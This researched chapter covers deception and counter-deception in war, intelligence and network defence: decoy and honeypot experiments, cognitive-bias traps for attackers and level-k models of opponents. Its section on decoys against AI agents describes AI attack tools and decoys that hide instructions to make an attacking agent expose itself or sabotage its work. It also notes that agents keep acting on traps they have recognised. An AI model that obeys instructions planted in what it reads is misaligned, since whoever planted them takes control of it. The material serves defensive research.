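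The SIM cards alone were weak evidence, since the same thing had happened a year before without an attack. They were stronger evidence alongside a plan that Hamas was known to have rehearsed. The agents could have estimated a likelihood ratio for the cards and combined it with the other warnings. Judging how badly Israeli intelligence did also requires knowing how many similar warnings had not been followed by an attack. The judgement should also allow for hindsight, which makes the right warning easier to pick out.

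The military's summary says that Hamas's deception "reinforced" a perception Israeli officers already held, which fits Heuer's account. It is less clear how much the deception contributed. According to Israel National News, a later committee found that the military had collected high-quality information before the attack. The committee listed a mistaken picture of Hamas and neglect of the Jericho Wall plan among six causes. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Major General Roni Numa, who was assigned to investigate the failures, blames reliance on technology.

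The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war, had also found that Israel underestimated its enemy, missed warnings and was unprepared. Israel had studied that failure for decades, so knowing about a past surprise may do little to prevent the next one. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, also sees the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy in the 1973 and October 7 failures. An independent inquiry might reach different conclusions, but Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the October 7 attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

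### Seeing deception everywhere

Greater suspicion can make a staff easier to deceive. Suppose a staff is 90% sure that the attack will come in the south and then hears the northern radio traffic. If it takes the traffic at face value, its estimate of the chance of a northern attack rises from 10% to 47%. If it assumes that southern attackers stage such traffic half the time, the estimate rises only to 16%. If it assumes that they always do, the estimate stays at 10%. If the attack does come in the north, the most suspicious staff will be the least prepared. Heuer calls it a paradox that the more alert analysts are to deception, the more likely they are to fall for one that reinforces what they already believe.

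Heuer thought a deception hypothesis was almost impossible to disprove, because nearly any evidence can be made to fit it. An analyst who finds no sign of deception can conclude that the enemy is hiding it well. The hypothesis also makes the analyst seem sophisticated for having seen through a trick, and it neatly explains events that may have come from accidents or misunderstood orders. People tend to explain an enemy's behaviour by its character, so they expect deception from an enemy they consider devious.

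Historical counts cannot show whether analysts suspect deception too often or too seldom. Whaley's cases include many deceptions that targets failed to notice. Heuer thought that wrongly suspected deception might be equally common but interested historians less. Ben-Zvi recommended giving more weight to specific signs of an attack, but did not consider the times when defenders had rightly dismissed such signs as exercises or bluff. Acting on every such sign would mean more false alarms.

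An analyst can test a deception hypothesis more easily by working out what the deception would require. If the northern lorries are a trick, the enemy must be able to spare them from the south, and somebody must have ordered them to move without unloading anything. Scouts could check both. It also helps to estimate the probability of deception before the evidence arrives, as the staff did when it assumed that southern attackers stage the traffic half the time. Otherwise the analyst can dismiss any unwelcome evidence as a possible trick.

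Refusing to decide is also risky because, as Pareschi points out, an intruder may deliberately leave evidence that fits no explanation well, to keep investigators from settling on one.

### Acting well on data that may be false

A defender may not have to find out whether a signal is genuine if one action works tolerably well either way. McEneaney and Singh, in *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* (2007), tested this idea on a small game. The Red player has four ground units, such as tanks, and tries to get at least one to a valuable Blue target. The Blue player has two armed drones, which need at least two turns to move from one road to another. Red can see everything, hide some units and use decoys to exaggerate others. At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving Red unit and 20 if Red reaches the target.

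Blue's simplest method is to work out where the Red units most probably are and play as if that were certain. Red can easily exploit this by putting decoys on one road and hidden tanks on the other.

A more cautious Blue also considers how much it would lose in each case. It gives every possible situation the score

log(probability) + κ × expected loss

and acts as if the situation with the highest score were the true one. The number κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets how cautious Blue is. Suppose the staff at the river thinks there is an 89% chance of a northern attack, in which it expects to lose 5 points, and an 11% chance of a southern one, in which it expects to lose 20. If κ is 0, it prepares for the northern attack. If κ is above about 0.14, it prepares for the southern one. If κ is very large, the staff ignores the evidence and always prepares for the worst.

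McEneaney and Singh's *deception-robust* method takes account of what the opponent may have done to the data. Blue considers every sequence of moves, hiding and decoys that Red could have used so far, and works out what its observations would imply in each case about where the Red units are. Three sightings on the right-hand road might mean three tanks, or one tank and two decoys with more tanks hidden on the left. This gives Blue a set of estimates, each with a measure of how well that sequence would have served Red. Blue then chooses the move whose worst result across these cases is least bad. The method needs a great deal of computing because the number of sequences multiplies every turn. If Red had ten options a turn, there would be 10,000 sequences after four turns.

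McEneaney and Singh ran 8,000 simulated games for each setting. The deception-robust method lost the fewest points on average. The cautious method came closest when κ was between 0.5 and 0.6, but with a large κ it did worse than the simplest method. A commander could not find the best κ by playing thousands of games against a real enemy. The deception-robust method does not need this tuning, but Blue has to know everything Red could do. McEneaney and Singh thought the cautious method might be the only practical one for larger problems.

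Network defenders have since adopted the same approach. Ariyur, Lawson and colleagues (2011), in *Deception Robust Control for automated cyber defense resource allocation*, proposed using it to direct the sensors and defences of a company network. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Metagames and Hypergames for Deception-Robust Control*, studied networks that control physical equipment, where an intruder may stay hidden for a long time, as Stuxnet did. Their strategies provably limit how much the attacker can gain, even if the defender never detects the attack.

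## Using deception on the opponent

A defender can also deceive its opponent. It has to choose a false belief that would lead the opponent to do something useful, find a channel through which the opponent will form that belief, and decide in advance what would show that the plan is working. Suppose the staff at the river now plans its own crossing in the south and wants the enemy's reserve out of the way. It sends a small force to attack in the north, where the enemy's drones and radio listeners will notice it. This is a *feint*, an action staged to make the other side expect something false. If the reserve moves north, the staff can commit its main force in the south. If the reserve stays where it is, the enemy may have seen through the feint or may just be unsure.

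| Method | False belief | Channel | Sign that it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military feint | The attack will come in the north | Enemy drones, scouts and radio listeners | The enemy's reserve moves north |
| Network decoy | This is a real file server | The intruder's own scans of the network | Somebody tries to log in to it |
| Police sting | This buyer wants the stolen cup | Informers, messages, a meeting | The thief brings the cup |
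| Bank's decoy account | This customer is about to pay | Messages to the scammer | The scammer reveals which account to pay |
| Scam-baiting bot | This is a confused pensioner | A telephone call | The scammer stays on the line |

Some signs prove more than others. An enemy reserve might move north for reasons unconnected with the feint. A log-in attempt on a decoy is much stronger evidence, because only an intruder, a curious employee or the company's own scanning software is likely to touch it. Decoys therefore avoid most of the false alarms that a low base rate causes in other detectors.

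The bank uses its decoy account to learn which money mule's account the scammer names, so that it can close that account. A scam-baiting bot is useful even if the phone company learns nothing, because a scammer who is talking to it cannot talk to a victim. In 2024, the British phone company O2 launched one called Daisy that plays a chatty grandmother. Wasting a scammer's time will achieve less if scammers also use bots to make their calls.

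### Decoys against professional hackers

Network defenders use several kinds of bait. A *decoy* is a simple imitation of a computer on a real network. A *honeypot* is a more elaborate fake that lets intruders in so that defenders can watch them, and a *honeytoken* is fake data, such as a password that sets off an alarm when someone tries it.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an early trial of decoys that researchers ran for the US government. Three *red-teamers*, professionals paid to attack an organisation's network and find its weak points, attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they knew nothing about the decoys and went for the machines that looked most vulnerable. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on the part of the network they attacked and received 83% of the attacks.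 When the attacks failed, the red-teamers blamed their typing or their tools.

Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 machines, although both kinds included decoys. Before the third attack, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none, and the team confidently identified real machines as fakes. Before the last attack, the team read the decoy system's manual. It then avoided setting off alarms, but only by using slower and older methods.

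A study of three people with no comparison group could not prove much, so the researchers ran a far larger experiment. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. More than 130 red-teamers each attacked a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans much as real machines do but could not be broken into. They also told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups on the first day. On the second day the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the effects would last, but by 2022 they had not finished analysing that data.

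*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first day's results for 123 of the participants. Some of the measures involve EternalBlue, a widely known attack on Windows to which the researchers had left several machines open.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
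|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attempts detected per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes and made fewer EternalBlue attempts, and both differences were statistically significant. Fewer of them copied valuable files, but that difference narrowly missed significance. They also sent about 25% less data to the real machines. All of them set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a watching defender would have been warned in time.

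Of the commands that named a particular machine, 52% named a decoy, which is about what random choice would produce, since half the machines were decoys. Unlike in the trial, the decoys did not attract more than their share of attacks, but the participants could not tell them from real machines. Only one person correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Some of the delay must have come from having twice as many machines to examine. Ferguson-Walter accepts this, but argues that adding targets is part of how decoys work in practice.

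The effect of the warning is less certain. Where there were decoys, participants who had been warned set off the first alarm after an average of 12 minutes, against 21 for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. They also aimed more attacks at decoys (3.4 against 1.7), but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of those without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the warning held attackers back, although the lower number of login attempts could also mean that it helped them give up on a decoy sooner. They left out comparisons that were not significant, which makes it harder to judge how many of the reported ones arose by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect of the decoys themselves, which appeared from the choice of weapon to the theft of files.

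A warning without any actual decoys had no significant effect, although one participant complained that the network was "filled with deception". The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, because on a real one attackers would find plenty of odd machines and broken services that they could mistake for traps.

Another experiment, the Moonraker Study, gave attackers false responses to commands they typed on a machine they had already broken into. Fewer of the deceived participants completed the task, and those who did took longer. The two experiments used different forms of deception, and both slowed attackers.

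### Exploiting an attacker's biases

Many of Tularosa's participants repeated attacks that could not work and blamed themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, wants to cause such errors on purpose. IARPA's *ReSCIND* describes a 45-month programme that began in 2023 and has run more than 20 studies with human participants. The programme's researchers build sensors that infer from network data that an attacker is prone to a particular bias, and triggers that bring out the bias.

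Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (2026), studied *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore how rare something is. They paid 33 skilled attackers $150 an hour to spend two one-hour sessions trying to steal files from a simulated company. Two servers looked freshly updated. One ran a fairly recent program with a known flaw, and the other ran something rarely found on a modern Windows server, such as a version of the Spring software more than ten years old. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who considered how rare this is would suspect a lure.

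In both sessions the outdated server held about 100 irrelevant files. In one session it also held about 20 bait files that resembled the ones the attackers wanted. Both sessions included the implausible program, so the experiment measured the effect of adding bait to it. In the table, *r* is the size of the effect (about 0.1 is small and 0.3 moderate) and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bait had no effect.

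| Measure | Change when there was bait | *r* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait files copied | Median rose from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | under 0.001 |
| Interactions with the outdated server | Median rose from 40 to 104 | 0.27 | 0.032 |
| Irrelevant files copied | Average rose from 0.45 to 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.032 |
| Time spent on the outdated server | Median rose by about half | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Real target files stolen | No clear change | 0.07 | 0.55 |

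The largest effect means little, because the other session had no bait to copy. The rise in interactions is more useful, since each interaction gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder. But the attackers stole as many real files as they did without bait, so the bait would protect a company only if somebody were watching the outdated server and responded.

Contrary to two of the researchers' hypotheses, their sensors did not agree with a standard questionnaire on base-rate neglect, and the questionnaire did not predict which attackers the bait would affect most. A third hypothesis, that the sensors would predict this, held only in part. The clearest link was that attackers who concentrated more on the outdated server tended to increase their interactions with it more when there was bait (a correlation of 0.38). Bhat and colleagues conclude that defenders can use the technique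 without knowing how biased a particular attacker is.

It is also doubtful that the attackers were making a mistake. In a later survey, 23 of them estimated how many of 1,000 updated Windows servers would run the programs in question. The typical answers for the two outdated programs were 20 and 50, so they knew these were rare. But they had already found such a program, and real companies do forget old software. The important question is whether a program like this is more likely to be an oversight or a trap, which the survey did not cover. The attackers also had almost nothing to lose by trying it in the experiment.

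### Two days in a booby-trapped network

Another ReSCIND project, GAMBiT, gave attackers much more time. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describe three experiments in which 19, 20 and 20 skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. The first and third groups met planted cues, each meant to bring out a particular bias, while the second group had none. Some accounts had names ending in "-adm" but no administrator's rights. A notes file contained a password that was quick but risky to use, and a slower, more reliable way in. A password-protected file of little value was meant to bring out the *sunk-cost fallacy* by tempting attackers to keep guessing because of the effort they had already spent.

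Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) count 22 people in the last group in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. They report that attackers without cues got further into the network than this group (*p* = 0.0495). These attackers also aimed 68% of their commands at the 13 machines on the route to the target, compared with 50% in the last group (*p* = 0.003). The last group set off more alerts on one machine near the start of the route. The evidence on how far attackers got is weak, because the result only just reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. The difference in where they aimed their commands is stronger evidence, although the groups worked at different times of year and may have differed in other ways.

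It is less clear which cues diverted the attackers. The notes file seems to have drawn attackers to the machine that held it. But attackers who met the fake administrator accounts did not use administrator accounts noticeably more, and took no longer to gain extra rights. Another cue made a common command close the attacker's session, but reconnections did not observably increase. Several cues were on the same machine, so the researchers could not easily separate their effects.

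Results from shorter exercises are mixed too. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, set puzzles at hacker conferences in Bangkok and Turin. Each puzzle had one web page with a flaw and one without. Some participants also saw log files that kept mentioning the secure page. The logs did not change which page people tried first. In one of the two puzzles, people in Bangkok who saw the logs spent 31 seconds on the secure page, compared with 10 seconds for those who did not. In Turin, the logs instead reduced the time people spent on the flawed page. Hitaj and colleagues describe their results as slightly contradictory.

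### Loss aversion or ambiguity aversion

What a defender should plant depends on which bias matters most. *Loss aversion* is minding a loss more than one values an equal gain. *Ambiguity aversion* is preferring known odds to unknown ones. For example, suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

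Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, argue that attackers usually face unknown odds, much like those of the second urn. An intruder in a hospital's network may know how often an attack on ordinary Windows servers works, but not how often one works on a program the hospital wrote itself. If intruders dislike unknown odds, the hospital could deter some of them by making its machines look unfamiliar. If they mainly dislike losses, making them fear losing the access they already have would work better.

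The researchers ran a program for each bias on the records of 29 GAMBiT participants, and loss aversion explained more of the attackers' behavior. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the design of the exercise, which had no penalty for being caught and so gave attackers little reason to fear unfamiliar systems. They propose a new experiment in which an attacker who fails against an unfamiliar system is likely to be thrown out of the network.

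Their reply is plausible, but GAMBiT uses loss aversion to explain both caution and haste. Its software counts cautious actions as signs of loss aversion, yet its designers also expected the bias to make attackers take the risky password in the notes file, because the slower route would feel like a loss of time. Loss aversion is little help to a defender until researchers establish what attackers regard as a loss.

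### Paid volunteers and real criminals

All these experiments used people who had agreed to take part, and most used small groups. Bhat and colleagues partly compensated for the small numbers by comparing each attacker's results across the two sessions, which controls for differences in skill. Tularosa was large enough to show the effect of decoys clearly. The research on biases is more vulnerable to chance findings, because its effects are smaller and researchers examined many of them in samples of a few dozen people.

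Red-teamers may also behave differently from criminals. Tularosa's participants were American professionals who, on average, scored as more agreeable and conscientious than the general population. Over half said their usual assignments lasted a week or more, but participants had one day for each network. They faced no live defenders and no risk of prison. Ferguson-Walter replies that a controlled experiment on criminals may never be possible, and that red-teamers do not necessarily differ from them in skill. A more sophisticated attacker might waste less time on decoys but would still have to slow down to avoid them.

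Attackers in experiments don't face the risks that criminals do, so they probably touch decoys more often than criminals would. The lack of risk has less effect on their ability to recognise decoys, but criminals with weeks to spend would have more chances to learn. Criminals could also buy the product and study it, much as the three red-teamers did by reading the manual.

### Decoys against AI agents

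An AI agent may not get frustrated, blame itself or mind wasted effort. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an attack program made up of several AI agents, within two months of its release in July 2026.

Early results suggest that decoys work on AI agents too. In *Perry* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, stole data in two of ten attacks on a network without decoys. It stole nothing in 30 attacks on networks with three different arrangements of decoys, and spent about 90% of its commands in those attacks on the decoys. The wasted commands are better evidence than the thefts, because even if decoys made no difference, both thefts would have fallen among the ten attacks without decoys about 6% of the time.

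AI agents have weaknesses of their own, such as limited memory and a tendency to act on whatever text they find. From late 2024, researchers hid instructions in decoys that made an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Newer decoys add fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, or give it false answers that build on one another.

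*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a system in which an AI model reads a website's source code before the site goes live and plans traps to suit it. Once a visitor is confirmed as an attacker, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the site, so a successful attack damages only the copy.

Agents can also learn to spot traps. *Say Shibboleth* reports that one attacking agent correctly identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale clues, and in 19% without them. Similarly, knowing that the network had decoys did not help the three red-teamers identify or avoid any, but they learned from the manual what would set off an alarm. But an attacker can easily copy a list of clues to a thousand agents. Recognising a trap may still not be enough, since *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites a 2026 finding that agents keep acting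 on traps they say they have recognised.

Few studies separate the effect of decoys from that of ordinary security improvements made at the same time. *Optional Traps* (2026) does this by comparing a network that has both with one that has only the improvements. Its decoys are only ordinary fake machines and a fake password, so the defence does not depend on how a particular model responds to hidden instructions.

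### Law, bystanders and upkeep

The law of war allows feints, dummy tanks and false radio messages, but it forbids *perfidy*, such as pretending to surrender or to be a medical team in order to kill. A lawful decoy can still harm bystanders, as when an army parks dummy tanks beside a village and the enemy shells the area.

Police stings can amount to *entrapment*, in which officers bring about a crime that the person would not otherwise have committed. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Nebraska farmer who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents had spent over two years sending him letters. English courts ask whether the police did more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime. Under that test, an officer can fairly safely pose as a buyer for a cup that a thief has already stolen, but pestering a museum's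 cleaner for months to steal it would risk entrapment.

A company's decoy server hardly raises this problem, because an intruder who reaches it has usually broken in already. Striking back is more dangerous. *Optional Traps* mentions Mantis, which can counter-attack an AI agent through the decoy it is exploring. Intruders often work from hijacked computers, so a counter-attack could damage somebody else's machine, and computer-misuse laws may forbid it anyway. A phone company that uses a bot against scammers likewise has to be sure that the caller is a scammer and not a delivery driver ringing from an unknown number.

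A honeypot needs constant work to keep it realistic, up to date, and safe enough that intruders cannot use it to attack others. Ferguson-Walter thinks this costs too much for many organisations and recommends simple decoys as a cheaper supplement to ordinary security. Buyers cannot easily judge these products, because there is no standard test and the makers publish little evidence that they work. Free versions need more maintenance. Even simple decoys need updating. For example, once a hospital has replaced its old Windows machines, decoys that still imitate them will stand out.

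## Estimating how far ahead the opponent thinks

A staff planning a feint in the north faces the same regress of "they think that I think" as the fugitive and the pursuer at the river. If the enemy recognises the feint, it will keep its reserve in the south, so the staff should make its real attack in the north. But if the enemy expects this change, it will move the reserve north.

Theorists have three main ways to stop this regress. One is *equilibrium*, which produced the fugitive's odds for the three bridges. *Level-k* models assume that people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player ignores the opponent's reasoning, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. *Quantal response* models assume that people make mistakes, but that the worse a mistake would be for them, the less likely they are to make it.

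### A smuggler and a guard

A smuggler can take a fast road or a slow one. A guard can watch only one road and catches any smuggler on it. Smugglers and guards who do not think about each other both pick the fast road. A level-1 smuggler expects the guard there and takes the slow road, while a level-1 guard expects the smuggler there and watches the fast one. The table continues the reasoning.

| Level | Smuggler takes | Guard watches |
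|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast road | Fast road |
| 1 | Slow road | Fast road |
| 2 | Slow road | Slow road |
| 3 | Fast road | Slow road |
| 4 | Fast road | Fast road |

If 40% of smugglers are level 0, 40% are level 1 and 20% are level 2, then 60% take the slow road, so the guard should watch it. A guard who chose a road by tossing a coin would catch half the smugglers. A level-4 guard would watch the fast road and catch only 40%, the same as a guard who had not thought about smugglers.

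The guard cannot easily work out the levels from arrests, because smugglers at levels 1 and 2 take the same road, and so do those at levels 0 and 3. The forecast also depends on what level-0 players do. If they pick a road at random, a level-1 smuggler thinks the guard is equally likely to be on either road and takes the fast one to save time. A level-1 guard has no reason to prefer either road, so level-2 smugglers take the fast one too. This puts 80% of smugglers on the fast road, so the guard should watch that one instead.

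Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption of level-k models. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, players at each level think the others are spread over all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. A level-2 guard would think that half the smugglers are level 0 and half are level 1, and so would have no preference between the roads. A level-3 guard would know the true mix and watch the slow road. People who think further therefore have more accurate beliefs, whereas in a level-k model they are wrong about nearly everyone. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, found in a direct test that people often do expect such a mix.

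A common formula for quantal response is

probability of an option = exp(λ × its payoff) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × payoff) for all the options

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose a smuggler thinks the guard watches the fast road 60% of the time, which gives a 40% chance of getting through on the fast road and 60% on the slow one. If λ is 0, the smuggler picks at random. If λ is 5, the smuggler takes the slow road 73% of the time, and if it is 50, practically always.

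In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players sometimes make mistakes, but their beliefs about each other are accurate, as in ordinary equilibrium, and each side knows how often the other makes mistakes. In a cognitive hierarchy, players make the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs are inaccurate. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate one another. In its experiments, players in some games both made imperfect choices and underestimated one another.

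### How many steps people take

In the *beauty contest* game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player assumes the others guess at random, which would make the average 50, and so picks 33. If everyone did that, the best choice would be 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but group averages are typically between 20 and 35.

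Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps that would explain such results. The median was 1.61 over 24 sets of beauty-contest data and 1.55 over 60 estimates from other games. They assumed that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. With an average of 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

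The estimated average depth of reasoning was about 1 for company chief executives, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. Depth also depends on the opponent. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people in an earlier experiment picked lower numbers, which indicate deeper reasoning, against graduate students than against undergraduates. A guard therefore cannot assume that a smuggler who was careless with one patrol will be careless with another.

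Camerer and colleagues also measured how much a forecast would help players, by comparing what they earned with what they would have earned by choosing the best response to a theory's prediction. In five sets of games, the cognitive hierarchy would have given players between 17% and 71% of the greatest possible improvement. Equilibrium would have given them between −4% and 39%, so in one set they would have earned less by relying on it. That set contained 22 games in which equilibrium players choose at random, as the guard does. The cognitive hierarchy was only a little more accurate than equilibrium there, but it would still have given players 35% of the possible improvement.

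Most of this evidence comes from people playing unfamiliar games for the first time. When the same group repeats the beauty contest, its average approaches 0. People may also think further ahead when the game is simple and competitive. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) reports that earlier research had found people generally reason no more than one level deep, but people playing zero-sum games behaved as if they reasoned three levels deep. These players were slow to learn what kind of opponent they faced.

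### Three hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors

Thinking ahead in rock, paper, scissors gives a player an advantage only if the opponent is predictable. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2020), 58 pairs of students played 300 rounds against each other. If both players in a pair had chosen at random, one would have won about 11 more rounds than the other just by luck. The actual gap averaged 19, so some players were exploiting their opponents.

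The students did not exploit their opponents' predictability very well. Winning players had few winning streaks, which suggests that they were using an opponent's overall tendency, such as playing rock too often, rather than spotting short patterns. An ideal opponent who used what a player had done in the previous round or two could have won by dozens of rounds. However, players took just over a second to choose, which left little time to plan.

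To beat an opponent that predicts their moves, a player has to work out what the opponent will predict. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 192 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight programs that predicted their moves. The two simplest programs each kept three counts, for example of how often a student repeated a move or switched to the one that beats it. Of the 47 students who played them, 39 came out ahead. The three most complex programs each kept 27 counts, covering combinations such as a student's last two moves. Against the two best of these, 8 of 46 students did at least as well as the program.

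The students said they had tried equally hard against every program, so frustration probably does not explain the difference. Brockbank and Vul suggest that limited memory does, but accept that people might also struggle to use a complicated pattern after finding it. Either way, a defender can conclude that both guards and smugglers can escape simple predictions of their behaviour, but that a program that keeps good records can predict them in ways they do not notice.

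### How language models reason about opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people play rock, paper, scissors against the same kinds of program. The human data came from the 411 people studied in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against programs with fixed habits, mainly because they found the habits sooner. People eventually won at a similar rate. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

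Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to find simple programs that predicted each player's choices. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini counted what the opponent played after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 used still more detail. None allowed for an opponent who was modelling the player in return, so Wang and colleagues classified all the players as level 1. These programs predict behaviour but may not describe how a person or a language model decides.

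Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games that avoid the guard's difficulty in telling levels apart. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly two points less than the other gets a 24-point bonus. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on, so each request reveals a different level.

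Zhang and Sarkar tested four models at up to ten levels. When told the opponent's level, three models chose correctly 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 41% to 54% of the time, usually because it stopped one step short. When the models had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, they were right 80% to 91% of the time in the game described above, but only 10% to 18% of the time in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. These results are for the most consistent opponents, whose moves were generated with a quantal response formula. Inferring the level is the more realistic task, because opponents such as smugglers do not reveal how far ahead they think.

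*Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing poker built up detailed descriptions of their opponents, and used them to deceive, only when their memory lasted from hand to hand.

Researchers also use language models as substitutes for human players, and the models can be a poor match. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes a study in which models guessed about 18 in the beauty contest and people about 37. Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions fell over ten rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. A bank that used such a model to predict scammers might expect too much foresight at the start and too little learning later. (The same problem affects wargames in which language models play states.)

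These results can go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 played rock, paper, scissors no better than chance and GPT-4 played worse than people.

### Adversarial risk analysis

A guard may not know how far ahead a smuggler is thinking, or what the smuggler wants or believes. In *adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, the defender assigns probabilities to all three.

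1. Describe the decision as the opponent faces it, including the options, the value of each outcome and the opponent's beliefs about the defender.
2. Put probabilities on the parts the defender does not know.
3. Draw values for the unknown parts at random and work out the opponent's best choice. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the opponent chooses an action is the probability of that action.
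4. Choose the action with the highest expected value for the defender.

Suppose a smuggler earns £10,000 for a delivery and nothing if caught. The slow road makes the delivery late, which the guard thinks has a 70% chance of costing the smuggler £2,000 and a 30% chance of costing £6,000. The guard also has to guess how likely the smuggler thinks it is that the guard is on the fast road.

| Smuggler's estimate that the guard is on the fast road | Probability the guard gives this | Choice if lateness costs £2,000 | Choice if lateness costs £6,000 |
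|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Fast road | Fast road |
| 60% | 50% | Slow road | Fast road |
| 80% | 30% | Slow road | Slow road |

In the middle row, for example, the fast road is worth 40% of £10,000, or £4,000, to the smuggler. The slow road is worth 60% of £8,000, or £4,800, if lateness costs £2,000, but only 60% of £4,000, or £2,400, if it costs £6,000. Adding up the six cases, which are few enough not to need a simulation, gives a 65% chance that the smuggler takes the slow road. If an arrest is worth £5,000 and watching the slow road costs an extra £1,000, watching it is worth £2,250 to the guard and watching the fast road £1,750, so the guard should still watch the slow one.

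The guard could also replace the guesses in the first column with a model of how the smuggler predicts the guard. *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Wang, 2011) describes a family of such models. In the first, the opponent treats the defender as purely random, and each later model adds one layer of reasoning.

Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, tested the method on a simulated convoy in a city with an insurgency. The city is a grid of 36 intersections. Each road carries a penalty and each intersection gives a reward on the first visit, but the commander has only estimates of both. At each move, the insurgent leader can send fighters to one neighbouring intersection, which cuts the reward there by 30%. A level-0 leader sends them to the best intersection. A level-1 leader expects the commander to avoid that intersection and usually sends them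 to the second best. The commander starts by treating the two types as equally likely and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each reward. For instance, an unexpectedly low reward at the best-looking intersection suggests a level-0 leader.

Across 100 simulated networks, the convoy earned about 70 points without an opponent and 30 to 40 with one. Commanders who allowed for an opponent earned nearly 5 points more than those who ignored one when an opponent was present, and nearly 5 points less when there was none. Because the gain and loss are similar, a commander should allow for an opponent only if the chance of one is at least about even. The level-1 leader did slightly less damage than the level-0 leader, because it usually attacked the second-best intersection.

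A gain of five points is modest when the convoy loses 30 or more to the opponent. The test was also fairly easy for the method, because the simulated leaders always behaved in one of the two ways the commander had considered, and the commander knew how large the cut would be. Banks and colleagues compared modelling the opponent only with ignoring them, so the study does not show whether the method does better than an equilibrium strategy.

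### The dispute over guessing the opponent's mind

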